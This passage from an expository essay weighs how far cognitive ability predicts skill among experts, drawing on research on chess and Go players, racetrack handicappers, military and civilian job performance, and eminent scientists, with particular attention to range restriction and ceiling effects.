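Ability may help only up to a threshold. Kell and Wai quote the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who put the threshold at an IQ of around 120. They also quote Ericsson and Robert Pool, who wrote that a higher IQ doesn't seem to help people who have already become scientists. If Gladwell is right, achievement should stop rising with ability above an IQ of about 120, in the general population as well as among experts.

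Kell and Wai cite contrary evidence from a long-running American study of people who took the SAT at 12 or 13. Of those in the top 1 percent of ability, 24 percent later earned a doctorate, compared with 31 percent of a group in the top 0.5 percent and 44 percent of a group in the top 0.01 percent. For patents, the figures were 5, 13 and 15 percent. All three groups are well above an IQ of 120, and the most able were also the youngest when researchers counted their achievements. However, only 24 percent of the most able group had published in a peer-reviewed journal, compared with 32 percent of the middle group. A doctorate or a patent also shows that someone has entered an expert field, not how good they are compared with others in it. These results count against Gladwell's threshold for success in general, but there could still be a threshold among working scientists.

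Skills may also become automatic, as in Ackerman's account, or come to rely on stored knowledge, as in the bypass hypothesis. If so, the effect of ability should fade as each person gains experience, even if nobody leaves the field. A threshold, by contrast, would make additional ability useless above a certain IQ, however experienced the person is.

Less able people may also choose to practise more, which would partly make up for their lower ability. Suppose one standard deviation of ability and one of practice each add 0.5 standard deviations of skill, and each additional standard deviation of ability leads people to practise 0.3 standard deviations less. Someone one standard deviation more able would then be only 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35 standard deviations more skilled on average. Unlike in the collider example, the less able really do practise more here, but ability still adds the full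 0.5 among people who have practised equally. If ambitious people are the most likely to compensate in this way, ability would predict skill less strongly among them than among casual players.

Finally, general ability may account for less of the variation in test scores among able people. In 1927, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability, which he called the law of diminishing returns. A clever person may be far better with numbers than with words, while someone of low ability tends to do poorly on everything. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. They found that as ability rose, the average correlation between tests fell, and so did the tests' g loadings, which measure how strongly each test reflects general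 ability. The effect hardly changed over that period.

If experts are mostly able people, this could make an overall IQ score less informative about them and specific abilities more important. It would not make intelligence as a whole less useful. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, also objected that supportive studies tended to compare higher ranges of ability with people whose IQs were below 78. A difference between those groups is weak evidence about the difference between IQs of 120 and 140. Range restriction can also mislead, because selecting people with high total scores lowers the correlations between the tests that make up the total, as it did in Belgium. A fair comparison needs an able group and a less able one with the same spread of scores.

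### Tests that are too easy

A test can't distinguish between people who get everything right. According to Kell and Wai, 1,700 American students in the high school class of 2017 had perfect SAT scores, as did more than 2,000 in the class of 2018. They can't all have been equally able. This ceiling effect lowers correlations among the best even when ability has a constant effect. If every member of an elite group has the maximum score, their scores can't correlate with anything.

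A ceiling on the measure of performance is more misleading, because it can look just like a threshold. If strong chess players solve every puzzle in a test, average scores will rise with IQ and then level off, even if the more able players still win more games. Supervisors who give all their good employees the top rating produce the same curve.

The study of adolescents avoided the SAT's ceiling by giving the test to 12- and 13-year-olds instead of the 16- to 18-year-olds who normally take it. The test is hard enough at that age to separate the top 1 percent from the top 0.01 percent. Scores also depend more on reasoning, since the children haven't yet learned much of the material at school.

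### Data that could settle the question

Where a profession has selected people on ability, it is better to compare regression slopes than correlations. A slope measures how much performance changes with each additional IQ point, and selection on ability doesn't change it if the relationship is linear. If the slope is flatter among experienced workers, ability probably has less effect on their performance.

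This doesn't work for people selected on skill. In the example of the top 1 percent, the slope of skill on ability falls from 0.32 to 0.03, which is an even steeper drop than the correlation's. But the slope of ability on skill stays the same. Each additional standard deviation of skill goes with 0.32 × 15 = 4.8 more IQ points on average, both in the elite and in the whole population. If researchers found that average IQ rises with chess rating up to master level and then stays flat, selection on skill alone would not explain the plateau.

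An even better study would recruit people before any selection, measure their ability, and follow them for years, including those who give up. Testing for an interaction between ability and experience would then show whether the advantage of more able people shrinks as they learn. Studies of large samples of soldiers who take the same aptitude test on enlistment and later perform standard job tasks come fairly close, though armies turn away the lowest scorers.

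Leaving weaker players out of chess records gives a different picture of how people learn the game. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared the international chess federation's database with the German federation's, each with about 120,000 players. The German records follow all members from the start. For a long time the international records covered only strong players, so people entered them already skilled, improved more slowly from then on, and were missing if they quit early.

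Statistical corrections can't fully replace such data. The usual method reverses the formula for range restriction, which requires knowing how people were selected and how much the population varies. Hunter and colleagues argue that researchers often assume employers selected people on the test itself, when they had used interviews, references and other information. They estimate that this led earlier meta-analyses to understate the correlation between general ability and job performance by about 25 percent. Correction also magnifies chance errors. For the sample of 90 elite performers, where the correlation was 0.10, it would widen the confidence interval to between −0.33 and 0.71, which is compatible with almost any view of how much ability matters.

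## Chess, Go and racetrack betting: what ability predicts among skilled players

Chess players leave better records of their skill than almost any other experts, so much of the research on ability among the best concerns them. Burgoyne and colleagues searched 2,287 articles for studies that measured both cognitive ability and chess skill in the same people. They found 19, covering 26 separate samples and 1,779 people. Among the rated players, ratings ranged from 1311 for amateurs to 2607 for an elite player.

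About four in five of the 82 correlations were positive. Chess skill correlated 0.24 with fluid reasoning, 0.22 with vocabulary and general knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with processing speed. The overall average was 0.24 (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.28). At that correlation, someone with 15 more IQ points than another person would be the better player about 57 times in 100. Numerical ability was the best predictor, at 0.35, compared with 0.19 for verbal ability and 0.13 for visuospatial ability, which many people consider the essence of chess.

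There were enough data on fluid reasoning to compare groups, with 45 correlations from 20 samples. Judging by how each study measured skill, about half the samples consisted of ranked players.

| Groups compared | Less skilled or younger group | More skilled or older group | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked and ranked | 0.32 (0.27 to 0.38) | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.25) | 0.004 |
| Rated below 2000 and rated 2000 or more | 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.23) | −0.10 (−0.34 to 0.14) | 0.159 |
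| Youths and adults | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.38) | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) | 0.002 |
| Ranked youths and ranked adults | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.53) | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) | 0.334 |

The first and third rows largely show the same finding, because every adult in the fluid reasoning data was ranked and most of the youths were not. When Burgoyne and colleagues compared only ranked players, the difference between youths and adults was no longer statistically significant. The second row comes closest to comparing good players with very good ones, but its result is inconclusive.

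Researchers also measured the groups' skill differently. Ranked players had ratings from tournament games, while nearly all the unranked players took a chess test, such as a set of puzzles. Solving puzzles on paper under a time limit is similar to taking an IQ test, and that similarity alone could have raised the correlation among the unranked players.

### Could selection explain the drop?

Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016), a press release on the meta-analysis, suggests one possible explanation, that strong players are a "winnowed" group who "all tend to be fairly bright". In the same release, Hambrick offers a different explanation, close to the bypass hypothesis. He suggests that a genius might become a skilled player fairly easily, while someone of average intelligence takes longer but eventually gets around the limitation.

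The formula for range restriction tells us how much winnowing the first explanation needs. For a correlation of 0.32 to shrink to 0.14,

$$u = \frac{0.14}{0.32}\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.32^2}{1 - 0.14^2}} \approx 0.42$$

If players were selected on ability, ability would have to vary only 42 percent as much among ranked players as among unranked ones. If IQs among unranked players vary as much as in the general population, the standard deviation among ranked players would be about 6 points. Nothing in the data suggests such a narrow range. The standard deviation of 14.8 mentioned earlier comes from studies that also included unranked players, but the 23 highly ranked children discussed below still had a standard deviation of 12, so strong players are not all about equally bright.

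Selection on skill is harder to rule out, because it hardly narrows the range of IQ. Its effect depends on how much the players vary in skill. The average standard deviation of ratings in the ranked samples was 148 points, compared with 200 in the Elo system as a whole. The ratio of the two, u, is 0.74, and the formula then predicts a correlation of 0.24 among ranked players. This accounts for 0.08 of the 0.18 drop and puts the prediction just inside the confidence interval for ranked players, which has an upper limit of 0.25.

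The 200-point figure is for rated players, however, and the comparison is with unrated ones. Skill among the unrated players would need a standard deviation of about 350 points to explain the whole drop. A spread that wide is conceivable in a mix of beginners and decent club players, but less so among schoolchildren who have all just learned the rules. We can't check, because the unrated players took chess tests whose scores don't convert into ratings.

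The results for narrower abilities are also inconclusive. The correlation between visuospatial ability and skill was 0.25 among unranked players and 0.05 among ranked ones, while the correlation for verbal ability barely changed (0.17 and 0.18). Selection on skill should weaken both correlations by about the same proportion. With a range-restriction ratio (u) of 0.42, the predicted correlations among ranked players are 0.11 for visuospatial ability and 0.07 for verbal ability. Although the verbal correlation didn't fall as predicted, both predictions lie within the confidence intervals. Selection probably explains a good part of the drop, and the evidence is too imprecise to show that anything else contributes.

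*Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a review of the effects of training in chess or music, reports that chess players outscore non-players on cognitive tests by about half a standard deviation, or 7 to 8 IQ points. The review found little evidence that such training improves thinking in general, so abler people are probably more likely to take up chess or to stay with it.

### The children whose IQ predicted worse results

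*Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2007) did more than any other study to create the impression that intelligence is useless to strong players. The researchers gave 57 children from school chess clubs in Oxfordshire four parts of a Wechsler intelligence test and a 55-item test of chess rules and puzzles. The children kept diaries of the time they spent on chess for about half a year, and they and their parents estimated how much they had played before that.

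Across the whole group, IQ correlated 0.55 with the chess test, and practice (on a logarithmic scale) correlated 0.90. With age, gender and practice held constant, one more standard deviation of IQ was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more chess skill, compared with 0.72 for practice. Most of this practice was playing games at the club, so Ericsson would not have called it deliberate practice.

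The elite group consisted of 23 boys who regularly played in competitions. They had an average IQ of 133, compared with 114 for the other children, and had typically spent about eight times as long on chess (roughly 630 hours against 80). Among these boys, IQ correlated −0.51 with chess rating, meaning that those with higher IQs tended to be weaker players.

The correlation between IQ and practice also changed sign, from 0.44 among all 57 children to −0.44 in the elite group. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that boys of more ordinary intelligence had to work harder to reach the same level. Since practice correlated 0.69 with rating in this group, the difference in practice accounts for much of the negative correlation between IQ and rating. Holding practice constant weakens that correlation to about −0.32, and with so few children, chance would produce one at least that strong about one time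 in seven.

Collider bias could produce the same negative relationship between IQ and practice without anyone working harder to compensate for a lower IQ. But selecting purely on rating would weaken the correlation between IQ and rating without making it negative, so the correlation of −0.51 must have some further cause. Possible causes are real compensation, boys entering competitions partly because they were keen, and chance. Burgoyne and colleagues give a confidence interval of −0.75 to −0.14 for this correlation.

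The result also depended on how chess skill was measured. When the researchers used the chess test instead of the rating, the correlation with IQ in the elite group was −0.21, which they could not distinguish from zero. The ratings were probably the better measure, since the boys had each played about 30 competition games in the previous year, but a finding about the role of intelligence in elite chess should not depend so much on the choice of measure.

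These players were "elite" for their age, which averaged 11. Their ratings averaged 1603 and ranged from 1390 to 1835, so most would have lost to a strong club player. We also can't assume that they later became masters. Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* reports research in which the most promising children, in chess and other fields, rarely became the best adults.

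These 23 boys had a large effect on the meta-analysis. The average correlation between full IQ scores and chess skill was only 0.10 across six correlations (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.38). Without the boys, the average rises to 0.24, the same as the average for the separate abilities.

Marcel Frydman and Richard Lynn got a different result with other gifted children. For *The general intelligence and spatial abilities of gifted young Belgian chess players* (1992), they tested 33 tournament players aged 8 to 13, whose average IQ was 121. The children scored much higher on the non-verbal half of the test (129) than on the verbal half (109), and the stronger players had higher non-verbal scores than the weaker ones. The study's correlation of 0.69 is the highest in the fluid reasoning data. Frydman and Lynn concluded that chess requires high spatial ability, but Bilalić and colleagues object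 that several of the non-verbal tasks don't measure spatial ability and that most depend heavily on speed.

### Tournament players over their careers

Adult tournament players are a better test than schoolchildren. In a study published in 2007, Roland Grabner, Elsbeth Stern and Aljoscha Neubauer gave intelligence tests to 90 of them, rated from 1311 to 2387. IQ correlated 0.35 with rating (confidence interval about 0.15 to 0.52), and numerical ability was again especially important. Chess experience was the strongest predictor, but intelligence mattered at least as much among these experienced players as it does in the average chess study.

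Several other studies of adults found no relationship. In 1927, three Soviet psychologists reported that eight grandmasters were no better than non-players on tests of general intelligence and visuospatial memory. *Planning abilities and chess* compared 25 chess players with 25 non-players and found no difference in fluid reasoning. The chess players did better on a planning puzzle that involves moving balls between pegs in as few moves as possible, but they took longer over it, so their advantage could come from a habit of thinking before they move.

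Small samples explain much of this disagreement. In a group of 25, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Grabner's team had found no significant relationship in an earlier study of 47 players, where the threshold is about 0.29. Their later study found a clear relationship in a larger sample that included players more than 1,000 rating points apart.

A single round of testing can't show how ability and practice work together over time. In *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, Vaci et al. (2019) followed players' ratings throughout their careers. Intelligence and practice both helped players improve and keep their skill, and more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and maintained their skill better in old age.

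If we substitute practice for knowledge in the earlier equation for performance, this makes c positive, whereas the bypass hypothesis requires c to be negative. Suppose c is +0.1 and ability adds 0.3 standard deviations of skill for a player with average practice. Ability then adds 0.5 standard deviations for a player whose practice is two standard deviations above average, so the abler player's advantage grows with practice.

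That result is hard to reconcile with Hambrick's suggestion that less able players eventually catch up. It is compatible with a low correlation among ranked players, since selection alone can produce one. But it isn't fully independent of Grabner's result, because it comes from players his team had tested. The design is much better than a single comparison, but players chose how much to play, and those who were improving fastest may have been the most eager to continue.

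### How much practice a master needs

Practice doesn't fully explain chess skill, because players need very different amounts of it to reach the same level. Guillermo Campitelli, who coached chess players in Argentina before he became a psychologist, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice* that "a lot of people that practiced much less than me achieved much higher levels." He and Fernand Gobet surveyed Argentine players and found that everyone who had become a master had practised for at least 3,000 hours. The slowest had needed more than 23,000 hours, nearly eight times as much as the fastest, and some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

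Players also differ in how long they take to become grandmasters. According to *Intelligence and chess*, Ruslan Ponomariov needed about seven years, Bobby Fischer and Judit Polgár about ten, and Pál Benkő more than 20.

In the survey, nobody became a master without thousands of hours of work, which suggests that long practice is necessary. But those hours varied eightfold among people who reached the same level, so hours of practice are a poor measure of what a person has learned from them.

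The difference may be due to general ability, but it may also be due to the age at which players start. Burgoyne and colleagues cite Gobet and Campitelli's finding that 24 percent of players who began by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with 2 percent of those who began later. Children may learn chess more easily, or those who start early may have parents and clubs that take the game seriously.

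The kind of practice also matters. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* uses time-stamped records from 44,213 Chess.com users instead of relying on people's memories. Players spent more than 90 percent of their time playing games, but activities resembling deliberate practice improved their ratings much more efficiently. Two players with the same total practice time could have had very different training. This supports Ericsson's view, but it doesn't explain why some people learn more than others from the same exercises.

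Howard (2009) studied the careers of international chess players and found evidence of a natural talent factor that limits the level a player eventually reaches. He inferred this factor from their careers, not from tests of ability, so it could include memory for chess positions, competitiveness or good early coaching as well as intelligence.

### Go professionals

Researchers know much less about Go, an East Asian board game. Korean professionals usually begin serious training as children. *Exploring the Brains of Baduk (Go) Experts* (2013), a brain-imaging study by Wi Hoon Jung and colleagues, compared fewer than 20 highly trained players with a control group. The experts' average IQ was slightly below 100 and no higher than that of the controls.

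If this is typical, a person of average IQ can become extremely good at a game that most people consider at least as difficult as chess. That would count against the claim that elite players need an IQ of 120 or more. But the sample is too small to show much about professional players in general. Many young players also cut back on ordinary schooling to train, which probably lowers their scores on the parts of an IQ test that rely on vocabulary and general knowledge. A group's average IQ also doesn't show whether higher ability helps its members play better.

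### Experts at the racetrack

The best-known evidence against the importance of IQ comes from gambling. In *A Day at the Races* (1986), Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker studied 30 men who had spent years going to harness races, in which horses pull a driver in a light two-wheeled cart. They asked the men to predict the odds at the start of each race, which depend on how the crowd has bet. They classed the 14 men who did this very well as experts and the other 16 as non-experts.

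The men then compared 50 unnamed horses with a standard horse, using records such as past speeds, and estimated the odds for each pair. From each man's answers, Ceci and Liker worked out statistically how he had combined the information. A simple method adds up points for each fact about a horse, while a more complex one lets the weight of one fact depend on others, so that a slow final quarter-mile counts for less if the horse had to go around other horses. The experts' answers fitted the complex model better. But IQ was unrelated to how complex a man's reasoning was, and both groups had an average IQ of about 100. Experts with low IQs reasoned in more complex ways than non-experts with high IQs.

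The two groups had also spent about the same number of years at the track. Since neither IQ nor years of experience separated the experts from the rest, the study is poor evidence that experience explains what IQ doesn't. The experts may have paid closer attention or studied the records more carefully, but years of attendance don't measure that.

Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry argued in a 1988 critique that the sample was too small and the measures too uncertain to support a conclusion that IQ didn't matter. Ceci and Liker stood by their result in a reply subtitled *When the Critics Go Fishing*, and accused the critics of searching the data for a correlation.

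Detterman and Spry were right about sample size. If 14 experts show a correlation of zero, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.53. Even with all 30 men, it runs from −0.36 to 0.36, which includes the average correlation found in chess. The comparison of average IQs is no more precise. With groups of this size, the two averages could come out nearly equal even if the experts' true advantage were 10 points.

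Ceci and Liker looked for devoted racegoers, whether or not they were good handicappers, so selection on skill is less likely to have hidden an effect of IQ than in most research on chess. Their clearest result is that men with below-average IQs can learn to combine many pieces of information in sophisticated ways within a field they know well, which refutes the idea that such reasoning requires a high IQ. We can't tell from the study whether a brighter person would have learned it faster, or whether the same men could have done it with unfamiliar material. Predicting the odds also means predicting what other bettors think, and a man can be excellent at that without picking more winners than they do.

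## Jobs: does intelligence matter less as workers gain experience?

Employers and armies have tested the mental ability of hundreds of thousands of people and recorded how well they later did their jobs. Few of these people were elite performers, but the samples are large enough to reveal effects too small to detect in a study of 50 pilots. Researchers can also compare recruits with people who have done the same job for years, which should show whether less able workers eventually catch up, as many managers assume.

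### Two models of what ability does at work

In *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (1986), Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge combined four studies of 1,474 people, covering job knowledge, supervisors' ratings and work samples (tests in which people carry out typical tasks from the job). In their model, ability improves performance mainly because abler people learn the job faster. For example, a mechanic who understands the manual at first reading knows more after a year than one who doesn't, and so makes better repairs. Experience also adds to job knowledge.

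They used path analysis, which divides the effect of one thing on another into separate routes. Each route has a coefficient, the expected change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same. For ability and performance,

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + (\text{ability} \to \text{knowledge}) \times (\text{knowledge} \to \text{performance})$$

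*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes) calculates an average correlation of 0.50 between ability and job knowledge from 11 older studies. Suppose, in line with that figure, that one standard deviation of ability adds 0.50 standard deviations of knowledge. Suppose also that one standard deviation of knowledge adds 0.7 standard deviations of performance, and that one standard deviation of ability adds another 0.1 directly. The total effect of ability is then 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.45. Among workers with equal knowledge, ability would add only 0.1.

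*A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance* (Hunter, 1983) had earlier used 14 studies to compare two such models, which differed in whether job knowledge directly affects supervisors' ratings. Path analysis can't prove which model is right because it assumes the direction of cause and effect. For example, good workers may learn more because they get more varied assignments. *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* reduces this problem with an experiment in which 200 students took tests of ability and job knowledge before they tried a computer simulation of dispatching trucks, so their performance couldn't have affected their knowledge. Knowledge predicted performance better than ability did, and it accounted for ability's effect.

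The psychologist Kevin Murphy proposed a rival model in *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* (1989). In his model, ability is critical in transition stages, when workers are learning new tasks or performing unfamiliar functions, and less important in maintenance stages, when they do work they know well. A nurse who has spent ten years on one ward can rely largely on routine, but ability becomes more important again when the hospital changes its equipment or puts her in charge of a department.

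The two models make the same prediction about beginners but differ on experienced people in stable jobs. Murphy's model predicts that ability will matter less to their performance, while Schmidt's predicts that it will matter just as much. Even if Schmidt is right that ability improves performance through learning, its effect should depend on how much there is to learn. Slow learners eventually catch up in a simple job, but fast learners can stay ahead in a job where people can keep learning for decades.

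### Civilian workers with ten years in the job

In his 1986 doctoral thesis, Michael McDaniel tested whether the relationship between intelligence and job performance changes as workers gain experience. He used records that the US Employment Service had compiled in the 1970s on 16,058 civilian workers, with supervisors' ratings and scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and visuospatial ability. Hambrick and colleagues report that the correlation between intelligence and ratings declined somewhat with experience. Among the 879 people with more than ten years in the job, it was still 0.20, or 0.29 after statistical correction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the uncorrected figure is about 0.14 to 0.26, so the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

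In 1988, McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter found that experience predicted performance best in jobs whose holders had little experience on average, and in jobs that made few mental demands. Experience therefore also predicts performance less well among experienced workers, presumably because a worker learns more between the first year and the third than between the eleventh and the thirteenth. This counts against the idea that experience becomes the decisive difference among veterans.

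Farrell and McDaniel used the Employment Service records again in 2001 to test Ackerman's theory that general ability loses importance only when tasks are consistent. They concluded that ability remained the strongest predictor in jobs with inconsistent tasks but not in jobs with consistent ones. Their detailed results support Ackerman less clearly, because they depend on which jobs count as consistent. When Farrell and McDaniel counted simple jobs as consistent, the correlation between intelligence and performance fell as workers gained experience, as Ackerman would expect. When they instead counted jobs that require a high tolerance for repetition, the correlation rose slightly. At the highest level of experience, performance correlated 0.25 on average with intelligence and 0.15 with perceptual speed.

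Supervisors' ratings are a weak basis for any of these conclusions. A supervisor who thought a new employee was bright may keep giving her high ratings out of habit, which would make the effect of ability seem to last longer than it does. Military researchers have avoided this problem by testing people on job tasks directly.

### Soldiers tested on their own jobs

In 1988, Schmidt, Hunter, Outerbridge and Goff analysed 1,474 soldiers who worked as tank crewmen, tank repairmen, supply specialists or cooks. Among those with up to five years of experience, scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test correlated with work-sample scores at between 0.38 and 0.42, with no clear trend as experience increased. Among those with more than five years, the higher- and lower-ability groups seemed to converge on most measures. These more experienced soldiers averaged 9.5 to 13 years, depending on the job,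 so the convergence could have begun well after the fifth year.

The result could also be due to chance. Only one of the study's 12 tests for an interaction between ability and experience was statistically significant, and 12 independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 46 percent of the time. Schmidt and his co-authors claimed only that ability predicts about equally well for at least the first five years.

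In 1980, the US Department of Defense began a much larger project to develop measures of job performance, including hands-on tests. In 1991, Alexandra Wigdor and Bert Green reported results for 7,093 people in 23 military jobs. The median correlation between the qualification test and hands-on performance was 0.26, or 0.38 after correction for range restriction. People in the highest of four ability bands outperformed those in the lowest by about one standard deviation in the first year of service, and by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations later. Even after more than three years, the lowest band had not reached the level at which the highest band started.

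Hambrick and colleagues obtained the project's data, which by then covered 10,088 people in 31 jobs, and calculated the correlation at different lengths of service:

| Time in service | People | Correlation between ability and hands-on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 747 | 0.34 |
| 13 to 24 months | 5,234 | 0.21 |
| 25 to 36 months | 2,338 | 0.19 |
| 37 months or more | 1,769 | 0.22 |

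The drop in the correlation after the first year is too large to be chance. Ability probably does matter more in the first year, which fits Murphy's model, since new recruits have to learn almost everything. The drop is unlikely to be due to poor performers leaving. By the formula for selection on skill, that would require the spread of performance to shrink by about 40 percent, as if the services had kept only the better half of their recruits, which is implausible. After that drop, the correlation stops falling, as Schmidt's model predicts.

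Hambrick and colleagues also fitted an equation to all the data at once:

$$\text{performance} = 50.0 + 0.096A + 8.12E - 0.052(A \times E)$$

Here A is the qualification test score and E is the base-10 logarithm of time in service, both measured from their averages. Performance has a standard deviation of about 10 points. Because E is a logarithm, each doubling of service adds the same amount, about 2.4 points for someone of average ability.

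A gap of 50 percentile points between two soldiers' test scores is roughly the difference between IQs of 90 and 110. After two years of service, about typical in these data, the abler soldier leads by 0.096 × 50 = 4.8 points. By this equation, the lead would shrink to 4.0 points after four years and 3.2 after eight. The less able soldier would need a little over six years of service to perform as well as the abler one does after two. So experience can make up for a moderate difference in ability in these jobs, but only if the less able person has about three times as much of it.

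The interaction term (A × E) explains only 0.05 percent of the variance in performance, and Hambrick and colleagues call its effect "virtually nil". That is fair for the first few years, but if we extend the equation to 20 years of service, the lead from higher ability falls to 2.2 points. Statistical uncertainty in the interaction alone means the lead at that point could be anywhere from almost nothing to 4.3 points. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the lead lasts a whole career. Hambrick and colleagues acknowledge that it might drop to near zero over a span like 20 years.

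In 2024, the same three researchers published a meta-analysis of these data across the 31 occupations, and again the interaction between ability and time in service was close to zero. Riot IQ's *The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable*, a summary on an IQ test's forum, adds that time in service predicted performance better than ability did in many of the jobs, especially in the Navy and the Air Force.

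In the combined data, ability predicted performance slightly better than time in service did, explaining 4.4 percent of the variance against 2.8 percent. If a service uses test scores to assign people to technical jobs, that selection alone could make time in service the better predictor in those jobs, as in professions that admit people by exam.

These are probably the best data available on ability and experience at work, because the tests were objective and the sample was about 200 times as large as in many studies of experts. But more than four in five people in the sample had served for three years or less, which few researchers would consider long enough to become an expert. The analysis also compares different people at each stage of experience instead of following the same people over time. If weak performers left and only the most diligent of the less able re-enlisted, the less able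 group would seem to catch up more than its members did.

Time in service is also a poor way to test Murphy's model, because it doesn't show whether someone's tasks are familiar. A sergeant with six years of service may have received new equipment last month. A better test would measure the same people before and after their work changes, to see whether the more able ones adapt faster and whether their advantage then fades.

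### How strong is the relationship overall?

For many years, psychologists usually put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. The figure comes from Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, which called ability the most valid predictor for hiring people with no experience in the job. In *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), they wrote that ability predicts performance better than job experience does.

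Recent estimates are much lower. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), by Paul Sackett and colleagues, pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16, and corrections raised it to 0.22. At 0.22, someone with 15 more IQ points than a colleague would outperform them about 56 times in 100, compared with 66 times at 0.51. The true correlation also seems to vary between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so values between about 0.1 and 0.3 would be common.

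Part of the correction allows for errors in measuring performance. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Psychologists commonly put the reliability of such ratings at 0.6, where 1 would mean no random error. Dividing 0.16 by the square root of 0.6 gives 0.21, so this step accounts for most of the increase from 0.16 to 0.22.

The dispute is mainly about the correction for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier meta-analyses made this correction far too large. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on an ability test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired falls to 60 percent of its original value, and a large correction is right. But in many studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen by other means, such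 as an interview. The highest correlation they could find between ability and another selection method was about 0.50. Hiring the top half by a method with that correlation reduces the standard deviation of ability only to about 92 percent of its original value.

The choice makes a big difference. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.25 between ability and supervisors' ratings, and correcting for unreliable ratings raises it to 0.32. If ability varies 92 percent as much among employees as among applicants, the final estimate is 0.35. If it varies only 67 percent as much, the value Hunter used for the Employment Service data, the estimate is 0.45.

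Sackett and colleagues made smaller corrections, or none where they lacked the necessary information, which reduced the old estimate from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, were now the best predictor. The further drop to 0.22 comes from the newer studies. Sackett calls the revision a "course correction" in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists. The revision also conflicts with the claim by Hunter and colleagues, described earlier, that previous meta-analyses had understated the relationship.

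Sackett's team then applied the new figures to hiring in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), which drew several replies. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends correcting for range restriction in studies of existing employees and rejects the much lower estimate. Cucina and Hayes defend Hunter's calculation by arguing that the Employment Service tested unemployed people looking for any kind of work, who probably resembled the whole workforce. They also cite clerical jobs, where ability correlated with performance at 0.23 in studies of applicants and 0.21 in studies of employees. This suggests that range restriction was about equal in both kinds of study, but it could have been slight in both.

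Their stronger objection concerns supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes compare how well reasoning tests predict these ratings and how well they predict scores in work simulations, which test whether people can carry out the tasks of the job. No corrections have been made to these correlations:

| Type of reasoning test | Supervisors' ratings | Work simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | 0.11 | 0.32 |
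| Verbal | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Based on formal logic | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Quantitative | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The dispute about range restriction can't explain differences this large. Supervisors' ratings and simulations correlate only about 0.20, so they evidently measure different things. A supervisor may rarely see the work, and may give high ratings to someone who is punctual and helpful.

Simulations are also biased, because some of them resemble written tests, as chess puzzles do. Hands-on tests are a fairer measure. Cucina and his colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.44 between the military qualification test and hands-on performance, close to Wigdor and Green's 0.38. About 0.4 therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the correlation with what people can do when tested, at least in military jobs. The correlation with supervisors' ratings is more likely between 0.2 and 0.3.

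Sackett's team objects that hands-on tests measure people at their best, but employers care about how they perform on an ordinary day. Cucina and Hayes reply that participants often know their results are only for research, so they may not try especially hard. Measuring people at their best is an advantage for studying expertise, because the question is how well they can perform.

All these estimates describe how well a test works for an employer choosing among applicants. People who apply to be engineers have already completed years of schooling that many others could not complete, so ability may vary less among them than in the general population. If ability varied 70 percent as much among applicants, a correlation of 0.22 among them would correspond to about 0.31 in the general population. Cucina and Hayes cite studies in which applicants for a given job varied only slightly less than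 the workforce, so this adjustment matters mainly for professions with long and selective training.

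## Scientists, executives and world-class performers

The studies of job performance mostly covered ordinary soldiers and employees. Research on eminent scientists, top earners and Olympic medallists covers people much closer to the top, but it usually measures success by prizes, pay or position, which depend on more than skill.

### Scientists and the IQ threshold

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Anne Roe gave hard tests of verbal, spatial and mathematical reasoning to 64 of the most eminent scientists in the United States. On an IQ scale, their median verbal score was about 166. The lowest was 121, which seems to support Malcolm Gladwell's idea that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of around 120.

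Additional ability may still help above a low minimum. If it didn't, eminent scientists would have the same mix of scores as everyone else above 121. In the general population, about one in 60 people who score above 121 also scores above 145, but more than half of Roe's scientists did. Converting such high scores to IQs involves a lot of guesswork, and a lifetime of reading improves verbal scores. But even if the scientists' true median were 145, scores above that level would be 30 times as common among them as they would be if ability above 121 made no difference.

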